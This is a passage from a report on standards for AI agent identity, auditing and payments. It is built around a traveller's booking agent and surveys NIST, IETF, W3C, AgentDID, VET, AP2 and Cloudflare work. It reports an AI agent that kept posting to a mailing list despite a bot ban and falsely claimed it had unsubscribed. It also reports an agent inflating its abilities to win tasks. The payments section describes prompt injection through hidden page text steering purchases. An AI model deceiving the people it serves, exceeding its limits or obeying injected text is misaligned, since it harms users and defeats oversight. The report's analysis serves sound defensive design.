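In the United States, NIST is working on the problem from the side of companies that deploy agents. Its February 2026 concept paper, by Booth and colleagues, covers five subjects, according to *AI Identity*: authenticating agents, authorizing them, making sure nobody can later deny an action, controlling prompt injection, and governance. *AI Identity* found the paper sound but without guidance that anyone could implement. The same month, another part of NIST began an initiative to develop standards that would let different companies' agent systems work together.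 The concept paper starts with agents inside one company, where a single administrator can assign every identity and cancel every token. No administrator has that control across Ruth, the operator, the seat company and the airline.

### Audit records

If nobody can check Ruth's intent in advance, a record of it might at least settle the dispute afterwards. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives an example much like hers. A user asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts the airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Each company has logs, but the user can't tell from them which of the three agents was at fault.

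Ordinary logging records events in one system, such as "payment executed". Auditing, as Kühlewind and Birkholz use the word, connects those events to what the user asked for, who passed authority to whom, and what each party was allowed to do at the time. It should also let an outside auditor check the records without trusting the agent. They propose four kinds of record, which in Ruth's case might contain the following:

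| Record | What it captures | In Ruth's booking |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Instructions, replies and approvals | Ruth asks for a flight to Boston for at most $400 |
| Delegation | Authority that one party gives another, with its limits | trip-71 lets the seat agent change seats until 15:07 |
| Authorization transition | A change in what a party may do | Ruth raises the limit, or disconnects the operator |
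| Action | What happened at the point where it took effect | The airline sells a ticket for $640 |

A shared trace identifier travels with the requests, in an HTTP header or inside the OAuth token, and every party copies it into its records. Each record also points to the event that led to it. The record of the seat agent's task, in the illustrative format that Kühlewind and Birkholz use, would look like this:

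```
{"event_id": "del-2",
 "trace_id": "ruth-boston",
 "parent_id": "act-5",
 "timestamp": "2026-12-01T15:02:00Z",
 "type": "delegation",
 "delegator": {"type": "agent", "id": "trip-71.operator.example"},
 "delegatee": {"type": "agent", "id": "seats.example"},
 "scope": ["seats.change"],
 "constraints": {"expires_at": "2026-12-01T15:07:00Z"}}
```

With the full set of records, an auditor could examine the $640 ticket step by step. If the interaction record gives a limit of $400 and no later record raises it, Ruth did not approve the price. The delegation records would then show whether trip-71 passed the limit to a booking agency's agent. The agency is at fault if its agent received the limit and ignored it, and the operator is at fault if trip-71 never passed it on.

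The operator might edit its records before the auditor arrives. Kühlewind and Birkholz offer two optional safeguards. One is attestation, which is evidence about which software produced a record and how it was configured. The other is a transparency log, a list whose entries can't be changed once added. The operator submits a signed record to the log and gets a receipt, after which it cannot deny that the record existed or swap in another version.

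However, a receipt doesn't prove that a record is true or that the log is complete. An operator could record a false limit of $700 from the beginning, or leave out an embarrassing step. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want each party to keep its own records, and services to record what they received rather than what the agent reported. The airline's record of a $640 sale would then contradict an operator's claim to have paid $400. But if Ruth typed her instruction into the operator's app, the only record of it would be the operator's. She would be better protected if her own device signed the instruction or kept a receipt for it.

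The draft is inconsistent about whether the auditing service must be independent. One passage requires the service to be separate from the agents it records. Another allows each agent's operator to keep its own records and exchange them with the other agents' operators, though the draft acknowledges that this places more trust in the operators. The second arrangement is cheaper and probably more likely to spread.

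Kieran Sweeney (2026), an engineer who commented on the plan, asked for guidance on chains in which some steps use cookies, API keys or other logins instead of OAuth. Most agents that use ordinary web pages today work this way. If trip-71 logged in with Ruth's cookie, the airline would have no token, so it couldn't read the trace identifier, and its record would name only Ruth.

The records could also expose a great deal about her. A shared trace identifier links her activity across every company involved, and the interaction records may contain her instructions word for word. For Flanagan's traveller, who was hiding a job interview from an employer, the records would include the reason for the trip. Kühlewind and Birkholz say guidance on redacting, keeping and disclosing records is still needed.

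They define auditing as happening after the event, and leave using the records to block an agent in real time out of scope. Delegation records would help with shutdown by listing the subagents to stop along with the main agent, provided that whoever stops it can read the records quickly enough.

### The attempt to start an IETF group

In May 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposed a session at the IETF's July meeting, with the aim of forming a working group. The proposers, who included Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft, expected about 100 people. Such sessions, called Birds of a Feather (BoF) sessions, test whether enough people want to work on a subject and agree on what it is. The group would reuse existing protocols where it could, extend HTTP and perhaps OAuth to carry the trace information, and design the records from scratch.

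The IETF's leadership declined Kühlewind's request on July 6, and the request's public history gives no reason. One possible reason is overlap with existing groups. In a May email thread at the IETF, *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026), Thomas Fossati saw "quite a lot of overlap" with WIMSE, OAuth and others. Another possible reason is competition for time. The IETF held five BoF sessions that July, and slides from one on protocols for communication between agents mention two more about how agents find each other and collaborate.

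AUDIT got its session at the next meeting, in San Francisco in November. The IETF agenda barred presentations of particular solutions. It allotted ten minutes to the architecture, including the difference between logging and auditing, and fifteen to three uses: consumers' agents, companies' cloud systems, and records of spoken and written conversations. Half an hour of open discussion about the scope and charter followed, then ten minutes for the chairs' questions to the room.

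No minutes or poll results had appeared by early December, so it is unclear how attendees answered. Their support would not have been enough to create a working group, because the IESG has to approve a charter first. Until some group takes up the work, companies can adopt the record formats privately, but an auditor who needs records from several companies will probably find that each uses a different format.

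## W3C groups: decentralized identifiers and credentials for agents

A Web Bot Auth signature links an agent to a web address, and an OAuth token is for use with a particular service. Several W3C community groups want agents to carry proof that anyone can check, including statements from third parties such as auditors. Their work builds on two finished W3C standards, decentralized identifiers (DIDs) and verifiable credentials. A DID is a name that its owner creates and controls with a key pair, without applying to a central registry. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about someone or something, usually identified by a DID.

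### A hotel checks an unfamiliar agent

Suppose Ruth also needs a room in Boston. Her instance, trip-71, finds a small hotel whose booking service has never dealt with operator.example. The operator has given the instance the name `did:web:operator.example:agents:trip-71`. The word "web" is the DID method, which determines how the hotel looks up the name. With this method, the hotel fetches a file called a DID document from operator.example. Other methods keep the document on a blockchain or put the public key into the name itself.

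The document lists the agent's public keys. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025) counts two advantages for agents. The document contains no personal attributes, and its owner can replace the keys without involving a certificate authority. The information the hotel wants is in the credential, shown here without the operator's signature:

```
{"type": ["VerifiableCredential", "TravelAgentCredential"],
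 "issuer": "did:web:operator.example",
 "validFrom": "2026-12-01T15:00:00Z",
 "validUntil": "2026-12-02T15:00:00Z",
 "credentialSubject": {
   "id": "did:web:operator.example:agents:trip-71",
   "operator": "Example Travel Inc.",
   "permitted": "hotel bookings"},
 "credentialStatus": {
   "type": "BitstringStatusListEntry",
   "statusPurpose": "revocation",
   "statusListIndex": "94567",
   "statusListCredential": "https://operator.example/status/3"}}
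```

The check goes as follows:

1. The hotel's service sends the agent a nonce.
2. The agent replies with a presentation, which contains the credential and the nonce and carries a signature made with the agent's private key.
3. The service resolves the agent's DID, meaning that it fetches the DID document, and checks the presentation with the public key it finds there. The nonce shows that the reply is not a replay.
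4. The service resolves the operator's DID and checks the operator's signature on the credential. It also checks the dates and confirms that the credential is about this agent, since a thief could have copied another agent's.
5. The service downloads the status list and looks at position 94567.

A status list is a row of bits, one per credential, which the issuer signs and publishes. A 1 at position 94567 means the operator has revoked the credential. The W3C standard requires at least 131,072 positions, or 16 kilobytes before compression. Because the hotel downloads the whole list, the operator doesn't learn which agent the hotel is checking.

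A hotel that keeps a copy of the list may miss a revocation until its next download, just as a site may miss a change to a key directory. *AIP* (2026), an Internet-Draft for an agent identity protocol, allows this delay at its lowest level of assurance. At higher levels, the service must check a live registry and refuse the agent if the registry doesn't respond.

So far the hotel has learned only what the operator says about its own agent. Credentials become more useful when someone else issues them. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives regulators and model auditors as examples of issuers. The agent could hold several credentials and show each service only the ones that service needs.

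A credential can also record a user's permission, as an OAuth token can. Vouched, an identity company, demonstrated this to W3C's Credentials Community Group in April 2026 with MCP-I, its extension of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to W3C's *CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* minutes (2026), the agent in the demonstration could freely browse a shop for a hammer. When it called the checkout tool, the server blocked the call and returned a link to a consent screen. The user's approval created a credential naming the agent and what it could do, and the checkout then went through. MCP-I therefore links the tool call to the user's consent, which MCP does not do by itself.

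### What the community groups have published

Four W3C community groups work directly on identity or trust for agents: AI Agent Protocol, Agent Identity Registry Protocol, Agent Declaration and Assurance, and Agent Trust Protocol (ATP).

| Group | Began | What it plans | Published by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Protocol | May 2025 | Ways for agents to find, identify and work with one another | A white paper, and first drafts of a protocol and of use cases |
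| Agent Identity Registry Protocol | April 2026 | A DID method, a credential format, trust levels and revocation | No drafts, and no chair chosen |
| Agent Declaration and Assurance | June 2026 | The Open KYA ("know your agent") Manifest, in which an agent discloses its model, owner, version and limits | No reports |
| Agent Trust Protocol | June 2026 | A DID method designed to resist quantum computers, and trust scores | No reports |

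The last two were then only days old. All four are a long way from a W3C standard, and W3C notes that hosting a group does not imply endorsing its work. At the April meeting, Manu Sporny described how the Credentials group had advanced other drafts. It published final versions, collected patent commitments from nearly all contributors, and transferred the drafts to the Verifiable Credentials Working Group, which is now taking them through the standards process. None of the four agent groups had got past a first draft by mid-2026. The agenda for a May *AI Agent Protocol CG Meeting* still listed a review of a formal proposal for standardization.

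DNSid, a related design from outside W3C, ties each agent to an existing domain name. It comes from Innovation Labs, which *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026) describes as a division of Identity Digital, a company that runs domain-name registries. Identity Digital (2026) says DNSid combines the domain name system with public-key certificates and a blockchain. Vint Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocol, TCP/IP, joined Innovation Labs' advisory council in July 2026.

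The company had published the design before Cerf joined, in *DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)* (Ihsanullah, 2026). The document is an individual Internet-Draft dated June 29, without the backing of a working group, and it expires on December 31 unless updated. Ihsanullah wants an identifier that lasts longer than the agent, because the agent's work may still matter after the program ends. That would help with complaints about agents that exist for only two minutes. Identity Digital also has a commercial interest in making domain names the basis of agent identity.

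### AgentDID: checking an agent's current state

A credential issued earlier can't show that an agent still works, so *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a test when two agents meet.

Their system gives each agent two key pairs. The person or company in charge keeps an administrative key for changing the DID document, and the agent gets an operational key for everyday signing. An issuer tests the agent before describing it in a credential. The issuer looks for a watermark in the agent's text to confirm which model the agent uses, calls the agent's tools, and runs benchmarks. This is meant to be more reliable than an agent's description of itself. Xu and colleagues cite a security analysis in which a malicious agent exaggerated its abilities on its "agent card" and won tasks from other agents as a result, without faking its identity.

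When two agents meet, one checks the other's identity much as the hotel did, and then tests its state in two ways:

- A readiness probe sets a small task with a deadline. In the example, the agent must summarize a text, look up the date and compute the text's hash, using specified tools for the last two.
- A context check has each agent hash its record of their conversation. If the hashes differ, one of them has lost or changed part of the record.

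Xu and colleagues registered 100 DIDs on an Ethereum test network. Registration took 15.37 seconds on average and would have cost about $0.88 on the main network. They then ran full checks with between one and 50 pairs of agents at once. Each check took about 13.5 seconds regardless of the number of pairs. The identity part took about 6.5 seconds of that, mostly spent waiting for the blockchain, and the readiness probe took about as long.

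A 13-second check is tolerable before a long task but too slow to run before every web request. Results from fifty pairs are also weak evidence of how the system would handle the "millions of AI agents" it is meant for. If each of a million short-lived instances needed its own registration, the fees would total about $880,000.

A dishonest agent could also pass the context check, because it holds its own signing key. It could keep an accurate copy of the conversation, sign that copy's hash, and act on different instructions. Xu and colleagues overlook this when they reason that an agent could pass with a false hash only by forging a signature or breaking the hash function. The context check is better suited to catching accidental memory loss than deception. The identity check covers a credential's expiry date but not any status list, so an issuer who discovers a mistake has no quick way to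 withdraw the credential. The agent's controller could remove the agent's operational key from the DID document, but the issuer could not.

### VET: proving what the agent ran

All the approaches described so far rely on the operator to run the agent it claims to be running. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) treats the operator as the main adversary and notes that developers have impersonated their own agents for financial gain. An operator could, for instance, secretly substitute a cheaper model or edit the model's answer.

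In VET, an Agent Identity Document lists the agent's model and tools, the code that prepares requests and reads replies, and the method for verifying each part. The agent's ID is a hash of this document, so any change to the configuration produces a new ID. The ID identifies a configuration rather than an instance or a user, so another operator could run the same configuration under the same ID.

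Most agents call a model on another company's servers. To prove what passed between them, VET mainly uses a notary:

1. The operator's computer and the notary jointly set up the encrypted connection to the model's server. Neither can complete it alone.
2. The operator sends the request and reads the reply. The notary handles only encrypted data.
3. The notary signs a short commitment to the whole exchange.
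4. The operator shows a verifier the relevant parts and hides others, such as its password for the model. The verifier checks them against the notary's signature and the identity document.

If the operator used VET and disclosed the relevant part of the request to the model, Ruth could see whether the request included her $400 limit. This is stronger evidence than the operator's own log, because the operator could not rewrite the exchange afterwards.

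Notarizing a call adds a delay that grows with the length of the conversation. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a direct call took 1.80 seconds, the first notarized call 2.46 seconds and the 32nd 6.61 seconds. Each new request repeats the conversation so far, so the notary has more data to process each time. Grigor and colleagues put the typical slowdown at less than threefold, but by the 32nd message four of the five models they tested exceeded that, and the worst took almost eight times as long as a direct call. They suggest summarizing older messages to limit the growth.

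They also tested a method with less overhead, in which requests pass through a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can attest to the program it runs. This added at most 18% to the time of a single call, but the protected program has access to the unencrypted data. Their demonstration trading agent used this method for public market prices and the notary for the model's decisions, which took 5.8 seconds each on average.

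VET cannot stop an operator from withholding embarrassing outputs or presenting an old proof as new. It assumes that the notary is honest and that the model's provider serves the model it advertises. It also doesn't protect Ruth if a malicious web page hijacks the agent, though the proof could help an investigator.

### Who vouches for the issuer, and what stops a fresh start

A scammer can create a DID, issue a credential to an agent and pass every cryptographic check, so the hotel still has to decide which issuers to trust. Xu and colleagues give each verifier a list of trusted issuers but don't say who compiles it. A small hotel will probably adopt a large company's list, and power could then concentrate among issuers, as critics fear it will at Cloudflare.

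Proponents mostly answer by tying issuers to something that already has an owner. DNSid uses domain names, and AgentDID's issuers can check that a controller's DID appears on a website with a verified domain. A domain name may still not lead to a responsible company, so participants in the April meeting planned to discuss further how to check the legal identity of businesses that run agents. *AI Identity* describes another approach, did:trail, a draft DID method with separate types of identifier for organisations, agents and self-signed identities. With these types, a service could at least see when nobody else had vouched for an agent.

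Self-created identifiers are also easy to discard. Some methods let anyone create new DIDs for free, and even AgentDID's $0.88 cost would hardly deter a fraudster. Credentials partly solve this, because an agent that abandons its DID also loses the credentials attached to it. But this works only if issuers recognise the person behind the new DID and refuse to replace the lost credentials.

Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, instead proposes anchoring identities in hardware, arguing that without such anchors one party can pose as many, which is called a Sybil attack. Getting a new identity might then require another device, but a permanent identifier also makes tracking easier. The Agent Trust Protocol group plans the opposite, a different DID for each relationship. This protects Ruth from tracking, but it would prevent services from linking their complaints about the same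 agent, which Chan and colleagues wanted to make possible. Unlinkable credentials are an attempt to reconcile the two aims.

### Overlapping projects and few users

The projects overlap, even in their names. Drake's draft and the W3C registry group have nearly the same name, and a third project, called Agent Identity Registry, approached the AI Agent Protocol group in April 2026, according to an email from Gaowei Chang (2026), one of that group's chairs. SyncTek's *Agent Trust Protocol (ATP)* (2026) is a different specification from the one behind the W3C group of that name. As early as May 2025, Cornejo (2025) complained on a W3C mailing list that developers would find it hard to choose among so many approaches.

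When the registry group started, Yasskin (2026), who works at Google, asked how it overlapped with Web Bot Auth. Grego Micha (2026), a co-founder of the foundation behind the proposal, replied that the two were complementary because Web Bot Auth covers websites made for people, while the foundation's protocol, ARIA, covers software interfaces and agents that work across organisations. An agent could carry credentials for both, and a revocation under ARIA would reach every system that had admitted the agent. Lewis (2026) also said the Agent Trust Protocol was meant to add to the AI Agent Protocol group's work, not compete with it.

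The division between ARIA and Web Bot Auth is convincing, because the Web Bot Auth charter excludes those interfaces. But the division doesn't explain why the remaining area needs several DID methods and several ways of scoring trust. A hotel that supports one DID method can't necessarily look up an agent that uses another.

Some working software exists. *AI Identity* reports that the company Indicio already issues credentials to agents, and Vouched has given MCP-I to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, where a task force is developing it into a standard. But AgentDID and VET are research prototypes, and the MCP-I shop was a demonstration. There is no evidence that websites routinely ask agents for such credentials.

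At the same April meeting, the Credentials group discussed an AI agent that had been posting to its mailing list despite a ban on bots. One member had emailed the agent and asked it to unsubscribe, and it had replied that it had. The chairs reported that it had not, and that they had needed help from W3C staff to remove it. They might have learned whom to contact from a credential, but only if the list had required one.

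Few services request credentials from agents, so operators have little reason to obtain them, and services have little reason to start requesting credentials while so few agents hold them. Web Bot Auth partly avoided this problem because Cloudflare could start checking signatures for a large part of the web at once. The W3C groups have no comparable partner so far.

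## Payment networks: proving that a person approved a purchase

Card networks have a stronger reason than most websites to ask an agent for proof, because someone has to bear the loss when a customer disputes a purchase. According to *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), a guide from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the bank that issued the card usually refunds the customer first. It can then pass the loss to the merchant through a chargeback, unless the merchant has good evidence that the customer authorized the payment.

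That evidence is weak when an agent makes the purchase. Chargeflow, a company that helps merchants fight chargebacks, says in *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) that the IP address and device data belong to the agent's operator, and that no browsing history shows a person choosing the product. 3-D Secure, in which the bank asks the customer to confirm an online payment, often can't run without the customer's own device. The operator's signature doesn't show that Ruth approved the purchase either.

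### Recognising the agent and the shopper

Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 and outlines it in *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*. The protocol uses the same signature standard as Web Bot Auth, but Visa vouches for the agent's key. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that merchants, or the companies that filter their traffic, check signatures against Visa's registry of approved agents. An operator therefore can't take part just by publishing a key on its own domain.

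Visa lists three kinds of information that the agent can send:

- Agent intent: the agent wants to look up or buy a specific product.
- Consumer recognition: the shopper has an account with the merchant or has dealt with it before.
- Payment information: optional card data in a form that suits the merchant's checkout.

With the second item, the airline could treat Ruth as a logged-in customer, but it could also connect the agent's visit to her. The first item describes what the agent is about to do, but it comes from the agent, so it doesn't prove what Ruth allowed.

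Mastercard's Agent Pay also starts with registration. Legal Context Protocol, an unofficial guide, describes "agentic tokens", which stand in for the card number. Each token is tied to a registered agent, according to Chargeflow. A changing security code lets the token pass through the ordinary card fields at checkout, so the merchant needs no new software. Agent Pay uses Web Bot Auth, largely unchanged, to recognise the agent.

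### Signed limits: AP2 and Verifiable Intent

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, records the user's approval in signed statements called mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers what the agent may pay and goes to the companies that handle the payment.

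A user who is present approves the exact purchase. A user who will be away approves "open" mandates, which contain limits, and the agent later signs "closed" mandates for one particular purchase. AP2's *Flow Examples* gives the order of events, which for Ruth would be:

1. The agent drafts the open mandates, including her limits and its own public key.
2. A "trusted surface", such as a wallet app or a part of the operator's app that contains no AI model, shows Ruth the terms. She confirms them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
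3. The agent chooses a flight, and the airline signs a checkout record with the details and price.
4. The agent signs the closed mandates with its own key. Both contain a hash of the airline's record, and each also contains a hash of the open mandate behind it.
5. The credential provider, for example Ruth's digital wallet, checks the payment mandates and releases a payment token. The card network may check them too.
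6. The airline checks the checkout mandates, and its payment processor checks the payment mandates.
7. The airline and the processor each sign a receipt.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows the signature in step 2 to be made with either a key that belongs to a credential Ruth holds or the operator's key. If the operator's key is used, everyone else has to trust the operator to sign only what Ruth approved.

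Mastercard and Google introduced a compatible design in March 2026. In the announcement, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent*, the company planned to build it into Agent Pay within months. The draft specification, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), has three layers when the user is away:

| Layer | Who signs | Contents | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credential provider | Ruth's email address, the last four digits of her card and her device's public key | About a year |
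| 2 | Ruth's device | Her limits and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3 | The agent | A payment record for the network and a checkout record for the merchant | About five minutes |

Each layer specifies the key that must sign the next one, so a verifier can follow the chain from the agent back to the credential provider. If Ruth is present, her device signs the final purchase and the third layer is not used. In this design the user's device always signs the approval, which protects the user better than AP2's option of letting the operator sign.

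### A $300 limit and a $340 ticket

For her flight home, Ruth lets the agent spend up to $300 and closes the app. The agent picks a ticket for $340. Simplified from the format in AP2's *Payment Mandate*, with amounts in cents, the two payment mandates would be:

```
Open mandate, approved by Ruth
{"vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
 "constraints": [
   {"type": "payment.amount_range", "max": 30000, "currency": "USD"},
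   {"type": "payment.allowed_payees", "allowed": ["Example Air"]}],
 "cnf": "(the agent's public key)",
 "exp": 1796223600}

Closed mandate, signed by the agent
{"vct": "mandate.payment.1",
 "transaction_id": "(hash of the airline's checkout record)",
 "payee": "Example Air",
 "payment_amount": {"amount": 34000, "currency": "USD"}}
```

Comparing the two reveals the breach. The credential provider must compare them before it releases a payment token, and should answer this request with a signed refusal. The network and the airline's payment processor can also detect the breach.

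The airline normally can't, because it receives the checkout mandate, whose standard limits cover merchants and items but not price. This helps Ruth, since a seller who knew her maximum price could charge exactly that.

If everyone follows the rules, the agent can't buy the $340 ticket. The purchase could still go through if the credential provider skipped the comparison, or if the agent ignored AP2 and paid with a card saved in Ruth's airline account. It could also go through because of a mix-up over units. AP2's definition gives the maximum in whole cents, but the example beside it uses 100.50. A provider that read Ruth's limit of 30000 cents as $30,000 would approve the ticket.

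An investigator could recompute the hashes to confirm that the mandates, the checkout record and the receipts belong together. The credential provider, network or processor could supply the payment mandates, and the airline could supply the checkout mandates, though AP2 does not yet define an automatic way to request them. As with audit records, these checks would not help if the operator had signed for Ruth and entered a false limit.

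### Who pays for the mistake

Neither AP2 nor Verifiable Intent determines who bears the loss from a disputed purchase. AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the mandates as evidence that a card network can use to decide a dispute, so the outcome depends on the network's rules.

Visa's rules do address agents. According to Chargeflow's summary of the October 24, 2026 edition, a registered agent provider may buy only within the criteria the cardholder set. But TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* quotes a clause that also makes the cardholder responsible for whatever the provider does, "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". Read literally, the rules would put the operator in breach for buying the $340 ticket and still require Ruth to pay for it. Visa can disqualify the operator from its programme, but that would not get Ruth her money back. The rules don't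 specify how much weight her bank should give the clause in a dispute.

The airline could also have to pay. If Ruth accepts that the agent was hers but objects to the price, Chargeflow expects an ordinary consumer dispute, which the merchant loses unless it can show that the order matched the mandate. This order didn't match, and the airline couldn't have known that when it sold the ticket.

Mastercard's public processing rules do not mention agents, according to FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, and TinyFish's *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This* found no dispute code for agents in Mastercard's May 2026 chargeback guide. American Express, by contrast, announced in April 2026 that it would protect eligible cardholders against charges that result from a registered agent's mistake, but the announcement did not cover the effect on merchants.

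US consumer law is also open to interpretation here. For credit cards, "unauthorized use" means use by someone without actual, implied or apparent authority. Ruth gave the agent authority, but only up to $300, and Chargeflow notes that regulators have not yet applied the definition to AI agents. No card network rule makes the operator pay for a chargeback, so Ruth's claim against the operator would probably depend on their contract.

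For business payments by bank transfer, a signature could settle liability if the parties agreed on it beforehand. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that a US company and its bank can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows that procedure in good faith, the payment generally binds the company even if nobody authorized it. A bank that adopted signed mandates as its procedure might be able to rely on this rule, but Ruth has no such agreement with the airline.

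### Cancelling an approval

Ruth may change her mind before the agent buys anything. AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows, and the sample mandates last an hour. The agent should also give her a way to manage active mandates. However, AP2's own verification steps do not include checking whether the user has cancelled. If Ruth cancels in the operator's app and the operator fails to act, her wallet may keep accepting the mandate until it expires, which under Verifiable Intent could be 30 days later.

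She could instead ask the wallet or her bank to cancel the agentic token. Because the token is tied to one agent, cancelling it should stop that agent from paying with it, and she should not need a new card. As with a cancelled OAuth token, this would not stop the agent itself, which could still pay with a card saved on a website.

EMVCo, which writes technical standards for card payments, has proposed a shared service that could close part of this gap. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes the draft, published on September 1, 2026. Banks, merchants and others could check whether a permission was still active and whether it covered a purchase. They would need this for cumulative budgets, such as a monthly grocery allowance, because each purchase can look acceptable on its own even when the total exceeds the budget. EMVCo presents the service as a complement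 to systems such as Verifiable Intent. Comments on the draft closed on September 30, and adoption is voluntary. A shared service would also gather people's shopping instructions in one place, whereas AP2 tries to give each company only the information it needs.

### Shared standards and live purchases

Google and Mastercard have handed their designs to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. PPC Land reports that in April 2026 the alliance announced two working groups:

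| Working group | Task | Chairs from |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic Authentication | How users authorize agents and services verify them | CVS Health, Google and OpenAI |
| Payments | Specifications for purchases that agents start | Mastercard and Visa |

The groups had begun work by then but gave no date for draft specifications. In November, Chargeflow still described AP2 as under development with the alliance. Because both large card networks chair the payments group, a finished standard would have a good chance of reaching ordinary checkouts. It might not change who is liable, because the networks write those rules separately.

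Some agents already make real purchases. In March 2026, Mastercard and the bank Santander completed what they called Europe's first live payment by an AI agent within a regulated banking framework, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. In July, Visa (2026) announced live purchases on the websites of participating European merchants, with more than 30 card issuers involved, according to TinyFish. Neither announcement is reported to include a count of purchases. Visa has said that AI-driven traffic to US retail sites grew 4,700% in a year, but that figure measures visits, not purchases.

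ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on November 13 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, avoids open-ended limits. Chargeflow reports that users approve each purchase with a biometric check, and must approve it again if the merchant, items, amount or delivery details change. Ruth would have seen the $340 price before paying it, but she would have had to be available to approve the purchase. The service is so far open only to adult US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro with eligible cards.

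### A vague instruction and a misleading web page

The $340 ticket is a fairly easy case because Ruth gave a number. If she asks for "a reasonable flight home", AP2 requires the agent to state what it thinks she wants and get her approval, so the agent turns her vague request into exact terms. It might propose a $600 ceiling, which she approves without much thought, and then buy a $590 ticket when a similar one costs $250. The mandate proves that she accepted the ceiling, but not that the ticket was what she meant by reasonable.

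More detailed mandates would help only up to a point. AP2's standard limit on items is a list of acceptable product IDs, so the agent can name particular flights but has no standard way to write "in the morning" or "not too many stops". Anyone may define new kinds of limit, but a verifier that doesn't recognise one must treat the check as failed. Verifiable Intent treats descriptions such as brand, colour and size as background information, not as limits for software to enforce. Operators may also prefer high spending limits, since fewer purchases will then fail. Ruth still benefits from having seen the $600 figure.

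The agent can also go wrong when her instructions are clear. According to AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations*, preventing prompt injection is infeasible at present, so the protocol treats every agent as a potential attacker and relies on limits to contain the damage. Hidden text on a travel page could not get a properly run wallet to approve $340, but it might get the agent to try spending the $300 twice. AP2 relies on ordinary code that the AI model can't influence to prevent this, and also lets the wallet reject a second purchase.

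But the hidden text could steer the agent to a nonrefundable $295 ticket when a better one cost $180. Every signature would be valid and the purchase would be within Ruth's limits, so a network that looked only at the mandates would probably hold her responsible. The mandates contain the airline's offer and the agent's choice, but not the pages the agent read before choosing. To show that someone had tricked the agent, Ruth would need the operator's logs or a notarized record like the ones VET produces. The operator may be reluctant to supply either if its agent was easy to fool.

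## Holding one user to account without naming them

Suppose 10,000 people, including Ruth, use the travel agent from operator.example. One of them, Max, has it repeatedly reserve seats on the airline's flights without paying, so other customers find the flights full. All 10,000 users' requests carry the same operator's signature, so if the airline blocked requests with that signature, it would shut out Ruth and 9,998 other innocent users along with Max.

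The airline can stop Max without learning a name. It could recognise that the reservations all come from one user, or set a limit for each user. Cloudflare gives websites a code for each user account, which lets them recognise a repeat offender. Anonymous credentials, which let people prove something about themselves without revealing who they are, can enforce the limit.

### The Intermediation Principle

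Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (November 5, 2026) mainly concerns hosted agents. According to Rijo, it lists 14 problems that agents cause for websites, including disputed orders and articles that an agent reads without anyone seeing the ads. It compares a hosted agent to a VPN, because requests reach the website from the intermediary instead of the user. Websites have been able to block VPNs and ask visitors to switch them off, but Cloudflare expects this to stop working once most traffic comes from agents. It gives no date for that and no figure for agent traffic today.

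Cloudflare's answer is its Intermediation Principle, a rule that the business relationship between users and sites, and everyone's security responsibilities, "must be upheld regardless of intermediation". A site should be able to recognise, serve and hold accountable a user who comes through an agent, as if they had come directly. It should also be able to recognise the agent and its operator, because an agent can do things no person could, such as working around the clock on many tasks at once.

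The principle could also limit what sites may ask for. Someone who looks up fares without logging in doesn't give the airline her name, so under the principle her agent shouldn't have to give it either. But the principle covers business as well as security, and a shop could cite it to demand the information it uses to recognise loyal customers or sell advertising.

The post also sets out a scale with four levels of user identity, so Cloudflare does not treat identity as all or nothing. The airline's needs vary too. It must have Ruth's legal name for the ticket, but a code would be enough to stop Max, and for a fare search it may only need to know that one user isn't making thousands of them. (These examples are illustrations, not Cloudflare's levels.)

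Cloudflare announced a coalition called Trusted Agent Delegation to turn the principle into standards, and the coalition plans to take the work to the IETF. Rijo notes that Cloudflare has not named the members. The membership matters because the operator knows which user is behind a request, and a standard for passing that information on will achieve little unless large operators adopt it. The coalition will also need a suitable IETF group, since the Web Bot Auth charter excludes authenticating end users.

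*See the agents, set the terms* (2026), which Cloudflare published the day before, describes the tools its customers can already use. AiSeek's summary of that post, *Cloudflare adds personal-agent analytics across security and account-abuse tools* (2026), treats passing information about the user through an agent as future work. This would require privacy-aware ways to send the information, judge reputation and establish accountability. For now, Cloudflare's customers can act against one user only if that user has an account with them.

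### How a Hashed User ID works

The code for each account is called a Hashed User ID. Lee, in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection*, describes it as a hash of whatever the visitor enters in the username field. In Max's case, it would work like this:

1. The agent logs in to the airline's site as Max. The site is behind Cloudflare, so the login passes through Cloudflare's servers.
2. Cloudflare recognises the request as a login and computes a hash from the username.
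3. The airline's security staff see in their dashboard that one hash accounts for most of the abandoned reservations.
4. They write a rule that blocks this hash. Ruth's agent has a different one and can still book.

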